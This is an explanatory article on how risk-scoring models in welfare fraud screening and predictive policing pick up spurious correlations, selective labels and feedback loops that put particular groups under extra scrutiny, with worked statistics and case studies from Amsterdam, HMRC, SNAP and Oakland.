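# Spurious correlation and overrepresentation in large datasets: how models put particular groups under extra scrutiny

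## How does a model put a person under extra scrutiny?

In risk-based screening, an organisation uses a statistical model to choose which people or cases to check more closely. Tax authorities, benefit agencies, police forces, border services and banks do this mostly because they have more cases than their staff can check. To build the model, software searches large datasets of earlier cases for characteristics associated with fraud, error or another unwanted outcome. It then looks for the same characteristics in new cases. Some of these associations are spurious, meaning that the two things vary together although neither causes the other. When a spurious association mainly affects one group, such as migrants or the residents of one district, members of that group face more questions and delays than other people who behave the same way.

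Many of the documented examples come from welfare benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that many US states already use predictive models to pick cases for review in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. A 2025 law gives states a reason to use these models more, because from October 2027 a state whose payment errors reach 6 percent of the benefits it issues must pay part of the cost itself. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff will review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, IBTimes UK, November 2026).

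### From old cases to a new referral

Take an invented claimant who works irregular shifts, has moved home twice in the past year and has reported everything correctly.

Before this claim arrives, the agency has assembled training data, a table of past cases that gives the facts on file for each case and a label for what a check found. What the model learns depends heavily on whose cases are in the table. In SNAP, state administrators draw a random sample of households every month, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the households again. A random audit like this shows the true rate of a trait in each group, as far as auditors can detect it.

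Amsterdam used past investigations to train a model for screening welfare applications, which it piloted in 2023 and then shelved. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are known only for the people someone chose to check. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, advises that a risk model must also account for the much larger group that nobody investigated, whose fraud status is unknown.

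Next comes training, which engineers also call learning. An algorithm gives each characteristic a weight and adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In a simple model with made-up weights, the sum for a claimant might be

$$z = -4.6 + 1.2 \times (\text{moves in the past year}) + 0.8 \times (\text{irregular earnings: 1 or 0})$$

and the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. This number is the risk score, which ranks how likely an offence, error or threat is. A claimant with no moves and steady pay scores 0.01. The invented claimant scores 0.20, and would score only 0.02 without the two moves. Real models are more elaborate. The SNAP model in Chohlas-Wood's study combines many small decision trees, and the household facts it uses include size, income, housing costs and the time since the last approval. Amsterdam's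 model used 15 variables.

The agency then uses a threshold to decide which cases its staff will check. Amsterdam sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports found in an earlier inquiry that Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients and investigated, on average, the 1,000 with the highest scores. Sending a scored case to a person for checking is called a referral, and a group's referral rate is the share of its cases that the agency refers. With a threshold of 0.10, the invented claimant is referred, but would not have been without the moves.

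Finally, an official opens the file and has to search it for errors, because the score gives little guidance about what to look for. As Chohlas-Wood explains, a risk model ranks cases without identifying any particular error in them, and a case near the top of the ranking may contain none.

The reviewer's findings go back into the records. FraudCaster, a commercial system for American benefit agencies, uses investigation outcomes to "fine tune" its scores, according to *Screening and Scoring Spotlight* by the US privacy group EPIC. This makes a feedback loop possible, in which a model's referrals produce the records that train its next version.

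### What a check costs someone who has done nothing wrong

A referral is not a finding of guilt, and agencies word their descriptions of the process carefully. The DWP said in a written answer of October 2026 (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A flag may lead only to a review, and the effect on the claimant may be small. The DWP runs a pipeline like the one above on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a median delay of one day when an official approves a request that the model had marked as high-risk.

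The consequences of a flag can also be much worse. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared its Child Benefit records with airline passenger data to find parents who had left the country. The comparison used no learned weights, but it shows what can happen to people after they are flagged. Between August and October HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, 38 percent of the claimants were ineligible, while 59 percent, or 14,156 people, either proved eligible or dropped out of the exercise because payroll records showed that they worked in the UK.

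Those who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Some said they had to hand over large volumes of bank statements or medical records, and some told reporters that losing the income without warning was stressful. HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. It closed 93 percent of these families' enquiries by the end of December, and by April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

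Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit them at home. Lighthouse Reports writes that investigators in Rotterdam reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to see how many people lived at an address, and that small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. Such checks also leave a record, and a later official or model may treat one enquiry as a reason for another.

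### Why wrong flags can outnumber right ones

More of HMRC's flags were wrong than right. This is common when the trait an agency is looking for is rare, even if its model is good.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 percent of them commit fraud. That 1 percent is the base rate, the true share of a population that has a trait. Suppose also that a model catches 80 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

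| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Does not | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 are false positives: people whom the model flags although they do not have the trait. The hit rate, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases in which the check confirms the suspicion. Here, if the checks are accurate, it is 800 out of 5,750, or about 14 percent. In general, with base rate $b$, a catch rate $c$ among the guilty and a wrong-flag rate $w$ among the innocent,

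$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{cb}{cb + w(1-b)}$$

Innocent claimants so outnumber guilty ones that a small percentage of the innocent is more people than a large percentage of the guilty. If 10 percent of claimants committed fraud, the same model would have a hit rate of 64 percent.

Random checks would uncover fraud in 1 case out of 100. A defender of this model can correctly say that it makes each check about fourteen times as productive, and a critic can correctly say that it is wrong about six of every seven people it flags. When a system is said to "wrongly flag only 5 percent", that figure is the share of all innocent people who are flagged. It doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to be guilty.

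### Where a misleading weight comes from

The false positives fall on people who share the characteristics with large weights, which makes them harder to accept than random errors. In the invented model, for example, each change of address has a weight of 1.2. The warning signs for food-benefit fraud in FraudCaster, a real system, include "excessive" address changes, shopping trips of 25 miles or more and two households on one internet address. But innocent people may move often because their tenancy is insecure, shop far away because their village has no supermarket, or share an internet address because they share a house.

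*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation: a non-causal relationship in the data that arises by chance or because a third variable drives the other two. The way the data were collected can also produce one. The weight on address changes could come from any of these sources.

The correlation could be due to chance. A few hundred past fraud cases may happen to include unusually many people who had recently moved, just as they may include unusually many people born in March. Chance correlations like these tend to disappear in new data.

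The correlation between moving and reporting errors could have a common cause. Insecure work may make people move often and also make their monthly earnings hard to report correctly, even though moving causes no errors. The University of Oxford's *Causal biases*, a set of teaching notes, calls the resulting distortion confounding. Such a correlation can be stable. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model that used brightness, which does not move the sea, might still predict tides fairly well.

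The agency's own checks may instead have created the pattern. If caseworkers used to open a check whenever a letter came back undelivered, they would have found many errors among people who had moved, while missing the same errors among claimants who had stayed put. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes correlations created by sampling to selection bias, which occurs when cases are not drawn fully at random, and adds that faulty measurement can create others.

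HMRC's exercise measured some travel wrongly because it used flight data alone. Northern Ireland residents who flew out from there and came home through Ireland, across the land border, looked as if they had never returned. For the second round, HMRC removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It at first also removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled elsewhere, but brought them back in April 2026 because their rate of non-compliance was comparable with that of claimants in the rest of the UK.

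The origin of a weight matters because the usual test of a model, trying it on records it was not trained on, catches only some spurious correlations. Correlations that arose by chance should fail the test, but those due to a common cause pass, as do those due to how the data was collected if the agency gathered the test records in the same way.

### How the weight reaches a group

Suppose recent migrants in the invented city mostly rent on short leases and move more often than other residents. The model will refer more of them even though it has no field for migration.

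People who call such a group overrepresented may mean that it is overrepresented in the records, with a larger share of the files than of the population, or of recorded offences than of true offences. They may also mean that it is overrepresented among the people the model flags. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version of Amsterdam's model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Too many files on a group can lead to too many flags, but a group with an ordinary share of the files can also attract extra flags because its members share a characteristic with a high weight.

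A proxy is a variable that carries information about membership of a group without naming the group; address changes would be one here. None of Amsterdam's 15 variables referred explicitly to gender or racial background, but the designers knew that some could still act as proxies.

The law becomes relevant when the group shares a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The DWP lists nine under Britain's Equality Act 2010: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, treating people differently because of such a trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls more heavily on people who have the trait. The rough equivalents in European law are direct and indirect discrimination. Adding points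 to a claimant's score for their ethnic origin would be disparate treatment. If an agency instead added points for changes of address, the rule would have a disparate impact if those points fell mostly on one ethnic group.

### Predicting the records and judging the person

A correlation can predict the records well without being evidence about the person. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. One model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and the model used its position to predict how common the disease was. The position gives information about the hospital but none about the patient's lungs.

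How much the hypothetical claimant's two moves should count depends on why the model gives them weight. If the weight came from chance, the moves should count for nothing. If it came from officials' past habit of checking people whose post was returned, the moves predict what those officials recorded and may not change the odds of fraud at all. The question is harder if moves and errors share a common cause. People who move often would then have more errors in their claims on average, which would give an agency with few staff a reason to check them first. But that pattern describes the group as a whole, and moving house is not part of any offence.

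Researchers disagree on what makes a spurious correlation objectionable. Bell and Wang began their survey of the machine-learning literature with 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because no human would use it, or because it did harm. A fraud model can use a correlation that holds on new data but is irrelevant to the task, harmful, and one that no human would use.

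Besides risk scores, Chohlas-Wood simulates a system in which a language model compares the documents in a file with the figures the caseworker entered and points the reviewer to any mismatch. This gives the reviewer evidence about a particular claim, such as a pay slip that disagrees with the declared wage, which the reviewer can confirm or dismiss. The claimant's risk score of 0.20 gives the reviewer nothing similar to check, because the file already records both moves correctly.

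## Why do large datasets contain correlations that mean nothing?

When a dataset records hundreds of attributes for each person, some of them will correlate by chance. Statisticians can calculate roughly how many of these chance correlations to expect and how strong they will look. Correlations that come from common causes or from the way an agency gathered its records are harder to deal with, because adding more people to the dataset does not weaken them.

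### Testing many variables at once

Suppose an agency holds 300 facts about each past claimant, and none of them has anything to do with fraud. An analyst compares each fact with the fraud records and calculates how often luck alone would produce a correlation at least that strong. If the answer is less than 5 percent of the time, the analyst calls the correlation statistically significant. An irrelevant fact will therefore pass the test 5 percent of the time, and the expected number of "significant" facts is

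$$300 \times 0.05 = 15$$

*Caveat emptor* (2019), a paper on the risks of using big data for human development, warns that analysts who test many hypotheses on a single dataset are very likely to find false results that pass statistical tests. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. If 15 facts about people passed a test for correlation with fraud by chance, an analyst who reported only those 15 would appear to have found the profile of a fraudster.

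*Exploring UK medical school differences* examined 50 measures of 29 medical schools, which can be paired in 1,225 ways. Of these pairs, 395 (32.2 percent) were significantly correlated at the 5 percent level. When the researchers filled a table of comparable size with random numbers, 55 correlations (4.5 percent) were significant. Chance therefore probably explains no more than about one in seven of the significant correlations in the real data, but the results don't show which ones. At a much stricter threshold of 0.25 percent, 201 correlations in the real data and two in the random data remained significant.

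The analyst with 300 facts could also use a stricter threshold by dividing the 5 percent by 300. But many machine-learning algorithms run no significance tests. They give weight to whatever improves the fit to past cases, so the apparent strength of the strongest coincidence matters.

### How strong a coincidence can be

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and zero means two variables have no straight-line relationship. In a sample of $n$ independent records, the coefficient for two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero. It scatters around zero in a bell curve, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

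Now let the algorithm compare the outcome with $p$ unrelated variables and keep the strongest correlation. On a bell curve, the probability of a value more than $x$ typical deviations from the centre shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The most extreme of $p$ values will lie near the point where that probability is $1/p$, which is at $x = \sqrt{2 \ln p}$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the typical size gives

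$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p}{n}}$$

With $p$ variables and $n$ records, the strongest chance correlation is about $\sqrt{2 \ln p / n}$, which gives 0.30 for 10,000 variables and 200 records. This approximation is slightly high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the full distribution for independent variables, which implies replacing $2 \ln p$ with $2 \ln p - \ln(\ln p)$ and lowers the estimate to 0.28.

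The strength of the strongest chance correlation depends far more on the number of records than on the number of variables. Going from 300 variables to 10,000 raises it by about 25%, while cutting the records to a quarter doubles it.

Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, showed the effect by simulation. They generated 60 records of 800 independent variables and noted the strongest correlation between the first variable and any of the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, then did the same with 6,400 variables. The strongest correlation rose with the number of variables, as the formula predicts (from about 0.47 to 0.54). They also looked for the four variables whose weighted sum best matched the first variable. With 6,400 variables to choose from, the best sum was practically indistinguishable from the first variable, although none of the four had any connection with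 it.

Risk models combine variables in this way, so a good fit to past cases proves little. Fan, Shao and Zhou fitted a model of one gene's activity in 90 people, choosing from 47,292 other measurements. The model selected 25 of them, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. They argue that this fit should be compared with the best fit that any 25 *unrelated* variables could have achieved in a search of that size. A model that has picked up coincidences also tends to understate its margin of error, because it treats some of the noise as explained variation.

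### A large dataset with little data on a small group

Some agencies feed hundreds of variables into one model, as Rotterdam did. With 300 variables and 12,000 past cases, the formula gives a strongest chance correlation of only about 0.03, which would do little harm. But suppose 50 of those cases concern people from one small migrant community.

| Records searched | Variables | Strongest chance correlation |
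|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 cases | 300 | 0.03 |
| 50 cases from one group | 300 | 0.48 |
| 1,140 cases from one group | 300 | 0.10 |

The agency has data on only 50 people in this group, however many other files it holds. Among those 50, some irrelevant fact will probably seem to be a strong predictor of fraud.

An algorithm may search inside such a group even if nobody told it to. A decision tree, the building block of the SNAP model described earlier, splits the cases by one characteristic, then searches within each branch for the next characteristic to split by. After several splits, a branch may hold only a few dozen people, and most of them may belong to one community.

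A chance correlation is as likely to lower the risk scores of people in a group as to raise them, so small groups as a whole need not look riskier. Their scores are less reliable, though, and if chance raises the scores in one community, the agency will keep checking the wrong people there until someone retrains the model on new cases.

The remedy is more data on the group itself. Reducing the strongest chance correlation to 0.10 would take about 1,140 cases from the community, which means the agency would need about 274,000 cases in all if the community's share of the files stayed the same. Fan, Han and Liu say one of the main benefits of very large datasets is that they can contain enough members of a rare subpopulation for researchers to study them, when in a smaller study researchers would have dismissed them as outliers.

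### Must a very large database contain patterns?

The mathematicians Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that a large enough database must contain patterns, whatever it is about. They were answering a 2008 *Wired* essay in which Chris Anderson wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and that science could manage without theories.

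Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order becomes unavoidable. For example, any party of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. This is because each guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If a guest knows three others, and any two of those three know each other, then those two and the guest all know one another. If no two of the three know each other, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning works in reverse when the guest is a stranger to three others.

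Van der Waerden's theorem shows that a similar order is unavoidable in long strings of digits. The string 01100110 has no digit that appears at three equally spaced positions, but adding a 0 to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible strings of nine zeros and ones contain such a pattern. The theorem states that, for any $k$, every sufficiently long string has a digit that appears at $k$ equally spaced positions. This is true even of strings produced by coin tosses, so finding the pattern is no evidence of a rule behind the data. Ramsey's theorem extends the point from strings to relations among any number of entries in a database.

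The theorems are correct, but "large enough" can be enormous. For strings of zeros and ones, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proved that the required length $W(k,2)$ satisfies

$$W(k,2) < 2^{2^{2^{2^{2^{k+9}}}}}$$

Ronald Graham conjectured a far smaller limit, $2^{k^2}$, but even that is about $10^{30}$ for ten equally spaced digits. These are upper limits, and the true lengths may be much shorter. Still, the theorem guarantees little about an agency's files. If all 300 facts are yes-or-no answers, 12,000 cases make 3.6 million entries. If coin tosses decided every entry, the average number of equally spaced runs of 40 identical entries would be about 0.3. Since the average is below one, some tables of that size contain no such run. A risk model also looks for a link between a characteristic and an outcome, not for a run of this kind. The formula shows that coincidences in an agency's data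 are very probable, but these theorems don't make them inevitable.

Calude and Longo conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. This definition covers correlations that arise by chance, but not those produced by common causes or faulty data collection. They then show that almost all possible strings are random, meaning that no program much shorter than the string itself can describe it. Fewer than one in $10^{82}$ strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6 percent.

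This count gives every possible string equal weight, but real files are nothing like random strings. Calude and Longo cite 13.6 percent as the average saving from good compression software. Such software routinely shortens ordinary files by an amount that would be almost impossible if the files were random. Their proof applies to the set of all conceivable databases and does not estimate how many correlations in a tax or benefit database are meaningless.

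The warning that more data brings more meaningless correlations is right if "more data" means more variables. Adding independent records for the same variables weakens chance correlations.

### Two lines that both go up

Records often aren't independent, especially when they are figures for successive months. Suppose the number of recent migrants in a city rises steadily for ten years. The number of benefit errors that officials record also rises steadily, because the city keeps hiring more officials. The two series will have a correlation close to 1. But because both simply rose throughout, the 120 monthly figures amount to little more than one observation.

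The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense-correlations" a century ago. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues measured how much these correlations depend on the simplicity of the series in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). They used a simple equation to generate pairs of series, with neither series influencing the other. Every pair had a correlation stronger than 0.3 when they set the equation to produce a repeating cycle, but no pair did when they set it to produce chaotic movement. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, since both series in a repeating pair follow the same equation and so repeat at the same interval.

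Their other experiment avoids that problem by using random series of 500 points. Fewer than 5 percent of unrelated pairs of jagged series had a correlation above 0.10, compared with roughly 25 to 40 percent of unrelated pairs of very smooth series. Hamzi and colleagues recommend first removing any trend, for instance by comparing month-to-month changes, and even then being sceptical of a strong correlation between two simple series.

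### Choosing a variable to reverse a weight

Someone with enough variables to choose from can also search for a coincidence deliberately. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, studied how an analyst could turn a positive weight in a model negative by adding one carefully chosen variable.

A variable's weight can change from positive to negative because it depends on the other variables in the model. Suppose that a characteristic and an outcome tend to rise together, so the characteristic has a positive weight. The analyst then adds a variable that resembles both but follows the outcome more closely. The model now relies mainly on the new variable for prediction, and it may give the characteristic a negative weight to correct for the overlap. This can happen even if the new variable has no real connection with the outcome, as long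 as its values happen to fit the pattern in this sample.

In their simulations, two variables both truly raised the outcome, and the analyst wanted to reverse the sign of one variable's weight while keeping the other's positive. With 20 records, weak effects and little correlation between the two variables, a search through a million random candidates succeeded in 94.5 percent of the runs where the original signs were right. With 100 records, it succeeded in 8.2 percent. When the true effects were also stronger, it never succeeded, even with 100 million candidates. The reversed weights were rarely statistically significant, so a convincing result is harder to find than a change of sign alone.

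Hu and Yang also tried the method on real measurements of gene activity in 120 rats. One gene had a weight of −0.018. They then searched 19,007 other measurements and added one to the model, which changed the weight to +0.214, significant at the 10 percent level. The new model also scored better on the usual measures of fit. But the original weight had a standard error of 0.119, so its sign was already uncertain.

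Anyone who reads a fraud model's weights to find out whether it penalises a group faces the same problem. A negative weight on recent migration does not show that migrants get lower scores, because other variables common among migrants may carry positive weights. The weight may also change if someone adds or removes a variable. Hu and Yang's most direct check is to fit the same model to independent data, where a relationship that existed only in the first sample should disappear.

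### Almost everything correlates a little

Many correlations with no practical meaning would pass that check, because they are real. Meehl (1990), a psychologist, called them the "crud factor". He and his colleague David Lykken had analysed the answers of 57,000 final-year high-school pupils in Minnesota to a 1966 questionnaire about their families, plans, hobbies and religion. They compared 45 variables, and 92 percent of the 990 possible pairs were significantly related.

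Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Eighty-three percent of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 percent of Lutherans. Meehl insisted that these differences were "facts about the world" rather than statistical flukes, and that they were stable in a sample of that size.

His explanation is that any human trait has many causes in a person's genes and life history, and those causes are correlated with each other. Two groups would be exactly equal on a trait only if all these causes happened to balance out, which is very unlikely. In a small sample, the resulting differences are too small to distinguish from chance. With 57,000 people, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although it accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variation.

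Sampling luck cannot explain most of these correlations. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology on the subject, includes a simulation with 1,000 independent variables and 1,000 records, in which only 0.2 percent of the correlations were stronger than 0.1. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) distinguishes statistical errors from errors of interpretation. A researcher who takes one of Meehl's correlations as support for a theory misinterprets it but makes no statistical error, since the correlation exists.

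An agency with a large file will therefore find statistically significant correlations very easily. These correlations can also easily fall along group lines. In Meehl's data on pupils, nearly every question he and Lykken examined had some relationship with religious denomination. If a similar questionnaire covered benefit claimants, and recorded errors differed slightly between denominations for any reason, many harmless hobbies and family facts would also predict errors slightly.

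### What a held-out test catches

Engineers with 12,000 cases might train a model on 9,600 and test it on the other 2,400. If people born in March committed unusually many of the frauds in the training cases by coincidence, there is no reason to expect the same in the test cases. The weight on March birthdays will then not improve the model's predictions on the test cases, and the engineers can remove it.

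Testing a model on held-out cases works less well for small groups. If the agency has 50 cases from one community, a random fifth of the files will contain about ten of them. Ten cases are too few to reveal a false pattern. They are also only 0.4 percent of the test, so the model can be wrong about all of them while its overall accuracy hardly changes. The test also becomes less reliable if engineers use it repeatedly. If they try 20 worthless models on the same held-out cases at the 5 percent significance level, they should expect one to pass.

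Correlations with a common cause pass the test because they are real. If insecure work makes people both move house and misreport their earnings, it does so among the held-out claimants too, and adding records only makes the estimate of that correlation more precise. Fan, Han and Liu compare a chance correlation to finding two unrelated people who look alike, and a real but unintended one to running into an acquaintance, both of which happen easily in a big city. They write that selection bias, measurement error and omitted variables can produce unintended correlations, and that agencies and researchers make these more likely by collecting as many variables as possible and merging data from different sources.

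They also show a way to test whether chance explains all the strong correlations in a dataset. Using data on 148 prostate-cancer samples, they fitted a model of one gene's activity and measured how strongly the model's errors correlated with 12,718 other genes. They then shuffled the rows, which destroys any real relationship but still allows coincidental ones. The original data contained more strong correlations than the shuffled data, so chance could not account for them all. Shuffling cannot show whether the remainder reflects biology or a fault in how laboratories collected the samples.

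Errors in how data is collected are the hardest to detect from within a dataset, because the held-out records come from the same source as the training records. Ten times as many flight records would still not have shown HMRC which Northern Ireland parents had come home across the land border. If HMRC had used those records to train and test a model that predicted who had emigrated, the test would have counted the model's mistakes as correct, because the held-out records would also have listed the returned parents as absent.

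The same is true of the caseworkers' habit of checking people whose post came back. Any files the agency sets aside for testing reflect that habit too, so a model that repeats it will look accurate. To find out whether people who move make more errors, the agency would have to check some claimants chosen at random, including those who never move.

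## How does overrepresentation in the records make a group look risky?

An agency knows about fraud only where someone has looked for it. If its staff have looked harder at one group, that group will account for a disproportionate share of the recorded fraud, even if its members commit fraud no more often than anyone else. A model trained on those records may give the group higher risk scores, and the resulting referrals can make the records even more skewed.

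### Frauds that nobody recorded

Suppose a city has two groups of 10,000 benefit claimants, and 5 percent of each group commit fraud. For reasons unrelated to fraud, officials have long checked one part of the city more often. As a result, they check 2 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True frauds | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 200 | 1,000 |
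| Frauds recorded | 10 | 50 |
| Fraud rate if unchecked people count as honest | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraud rate among checked people | 5% | 5% |

Group B has half of the fraudsters but five-sixths of the recorded frauds. If a model's engineers count the 18,800 people nobody checked as honest, group B looks five times as risky as group A. Engineers can easily do this by accident, because a file without a fraud marker looks the same whether an official checked it and found nothing or never opened it.

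If the engineers use only the 1,200 checked people, they get the correct fraud rate of 5 percent for both groups, but only because the officials in this example chose people within each group without regard to fraud. In practice, officials often check people they already suspect. Suppose the officials had checked people in group A only after a strong tip-off, and had found fraud in 40 of the 200 cases. Group A would then have a fraud rate of 20 percent among checked people and look four times as risky as group B.

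Selective labels can distort comparisons between groups in either direction. When officials check a group on flimsy grounds, its members look riskier if engineers count recorded frauds, and safer if they use the hit rate, which is the share of checks that find fraud. Engineers can't tell from the files how large the error is unless officials recorded why they made each check or checked some people at random.

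### When the records decide where to look next

Now suppose the agency can make 1,200 checks a year and divides them in proportion to the frauds it found in each group the year before. It found 10 frauds in group A and 50 in group B, so it again makes 200 checks in group A and 1,000 in group B. Apart from chance, it finds 10 and 50 frauds again. The gap stays the same because each year's records appear to justify the next year's division.

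*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop mathematically. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can decide where to patrol. In the paper's simplest model, an urn contains one red ball for each recorded crime in area A and one black ball for each recorded crime in area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the only police officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

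When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols that go to area A is a random draw from a beta distribution,

$$\text{share of A} \sim \text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start. The average of this distribution is $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, which is just area A's share of the original records. The crime rate does not appear in the formula. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division of the patrols is equally likely. If it starts with 10 red balls and 50 black ones, area A will usually end up with between 7 and 26 percent of the patrols, although it has half of the crime.

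The result changes if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to area A and 11 percent of visits to area B. The probability that the next new ball is black is

$$\frac{11\,n_B}{10\,n_A + 11\,n_B}$$

This is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 percent as long as the urn starts with some balls of each colour. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52 percent of them to area B.

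The proof describes where the patrols eventually end up, but getting there can take an extremely long time. In this urn, when the number of red balls grows by some factor, the number of black balls grows by roughly that factor raised to the power 1.1. Starting from an even split, area B would receive 90 percent of the patrols only after the number of red balls had grown about 3.5 billion times. Patrols concentrate much faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the software discards old records.

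Reports from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is there. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the true crime rates, and let $w_d$ and $w_r$ be the weights that the records give to crimes discovered by patrols and crimes reported by residents. The share $x$ of patrols going to area A stops changing when it equals area A's share of the new records:

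$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{\lambda_A\,(w_d\,x + w_r)}{\lambda_B\,(w_d\,(1-x) + w_r)}$$

If all recorded crimes come from patrols, $w_r$ is zero, and no value of $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation unless the crime rates are equal. So when patrols follow the number of recorded crimes, any difference in crime rates eventually leaves one area with all the patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and area B has twice as much crime as area A, area B ends up with 73 percent of the patrols instead of the correct 67 percent.

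### Drug records in Oakland

To find out how far police records depart from actual crime, a researcher needs another measure of crime. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac developed one for illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with answers from a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map.

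Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then fed Oakland's drug-crime records into an algorithm that the company PredPol had published. It forecasts the crime rate in map square $r$ on day $t$ as

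$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term is the square's background rate. Each crime recorded there at an earlier time $t_i$ adds to the forecast, by an amount that fades over time. The constants $\theta$ and $\omega$ set the size of this effect and how quickly it fades. The formula is based on models of earthquake aftershocks and uses no information about the residents.

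For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been subject to these patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times that of white residents. Drug use was roughly equal across all these groups, according to the survey-based estimates.

That disparity came from the existing records alone. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in a targeted square by 20 percent, and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. Compared with a simulation without the extra crimes, the algorithm's forecasts for targeted squares rose further and further above those for other squares over the simulated year. Lum and Isaac chose the 20 percent for illustration rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows the direction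 of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a real city.

PredPol rejected such criticism, arguing that its software could not cause the civil rights violations seen with other systems because it used no data on race (The Markup, 2021). The Oakland simulation used no data on race either, and the disparity still appeared. But The Markup points out that Lum and Isaac did not study any predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force.

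Lum answered other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Some critics said that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that the article had simplified the wording. Another objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that drug use is one of the few offences for which survey data can be compared with police records.

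A more serious objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes may not show where drug crime happens. Lum cited research showing that most drug use happens indoors, and noted that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession. The remaining third or so may have involved dealing, which could well be more concentrated than drug use, so some of the 200-fold gap may be real. The objection applies less to the feedback simulation, because adding records wherever police patrol would distort the data even if the original map had been accurate.

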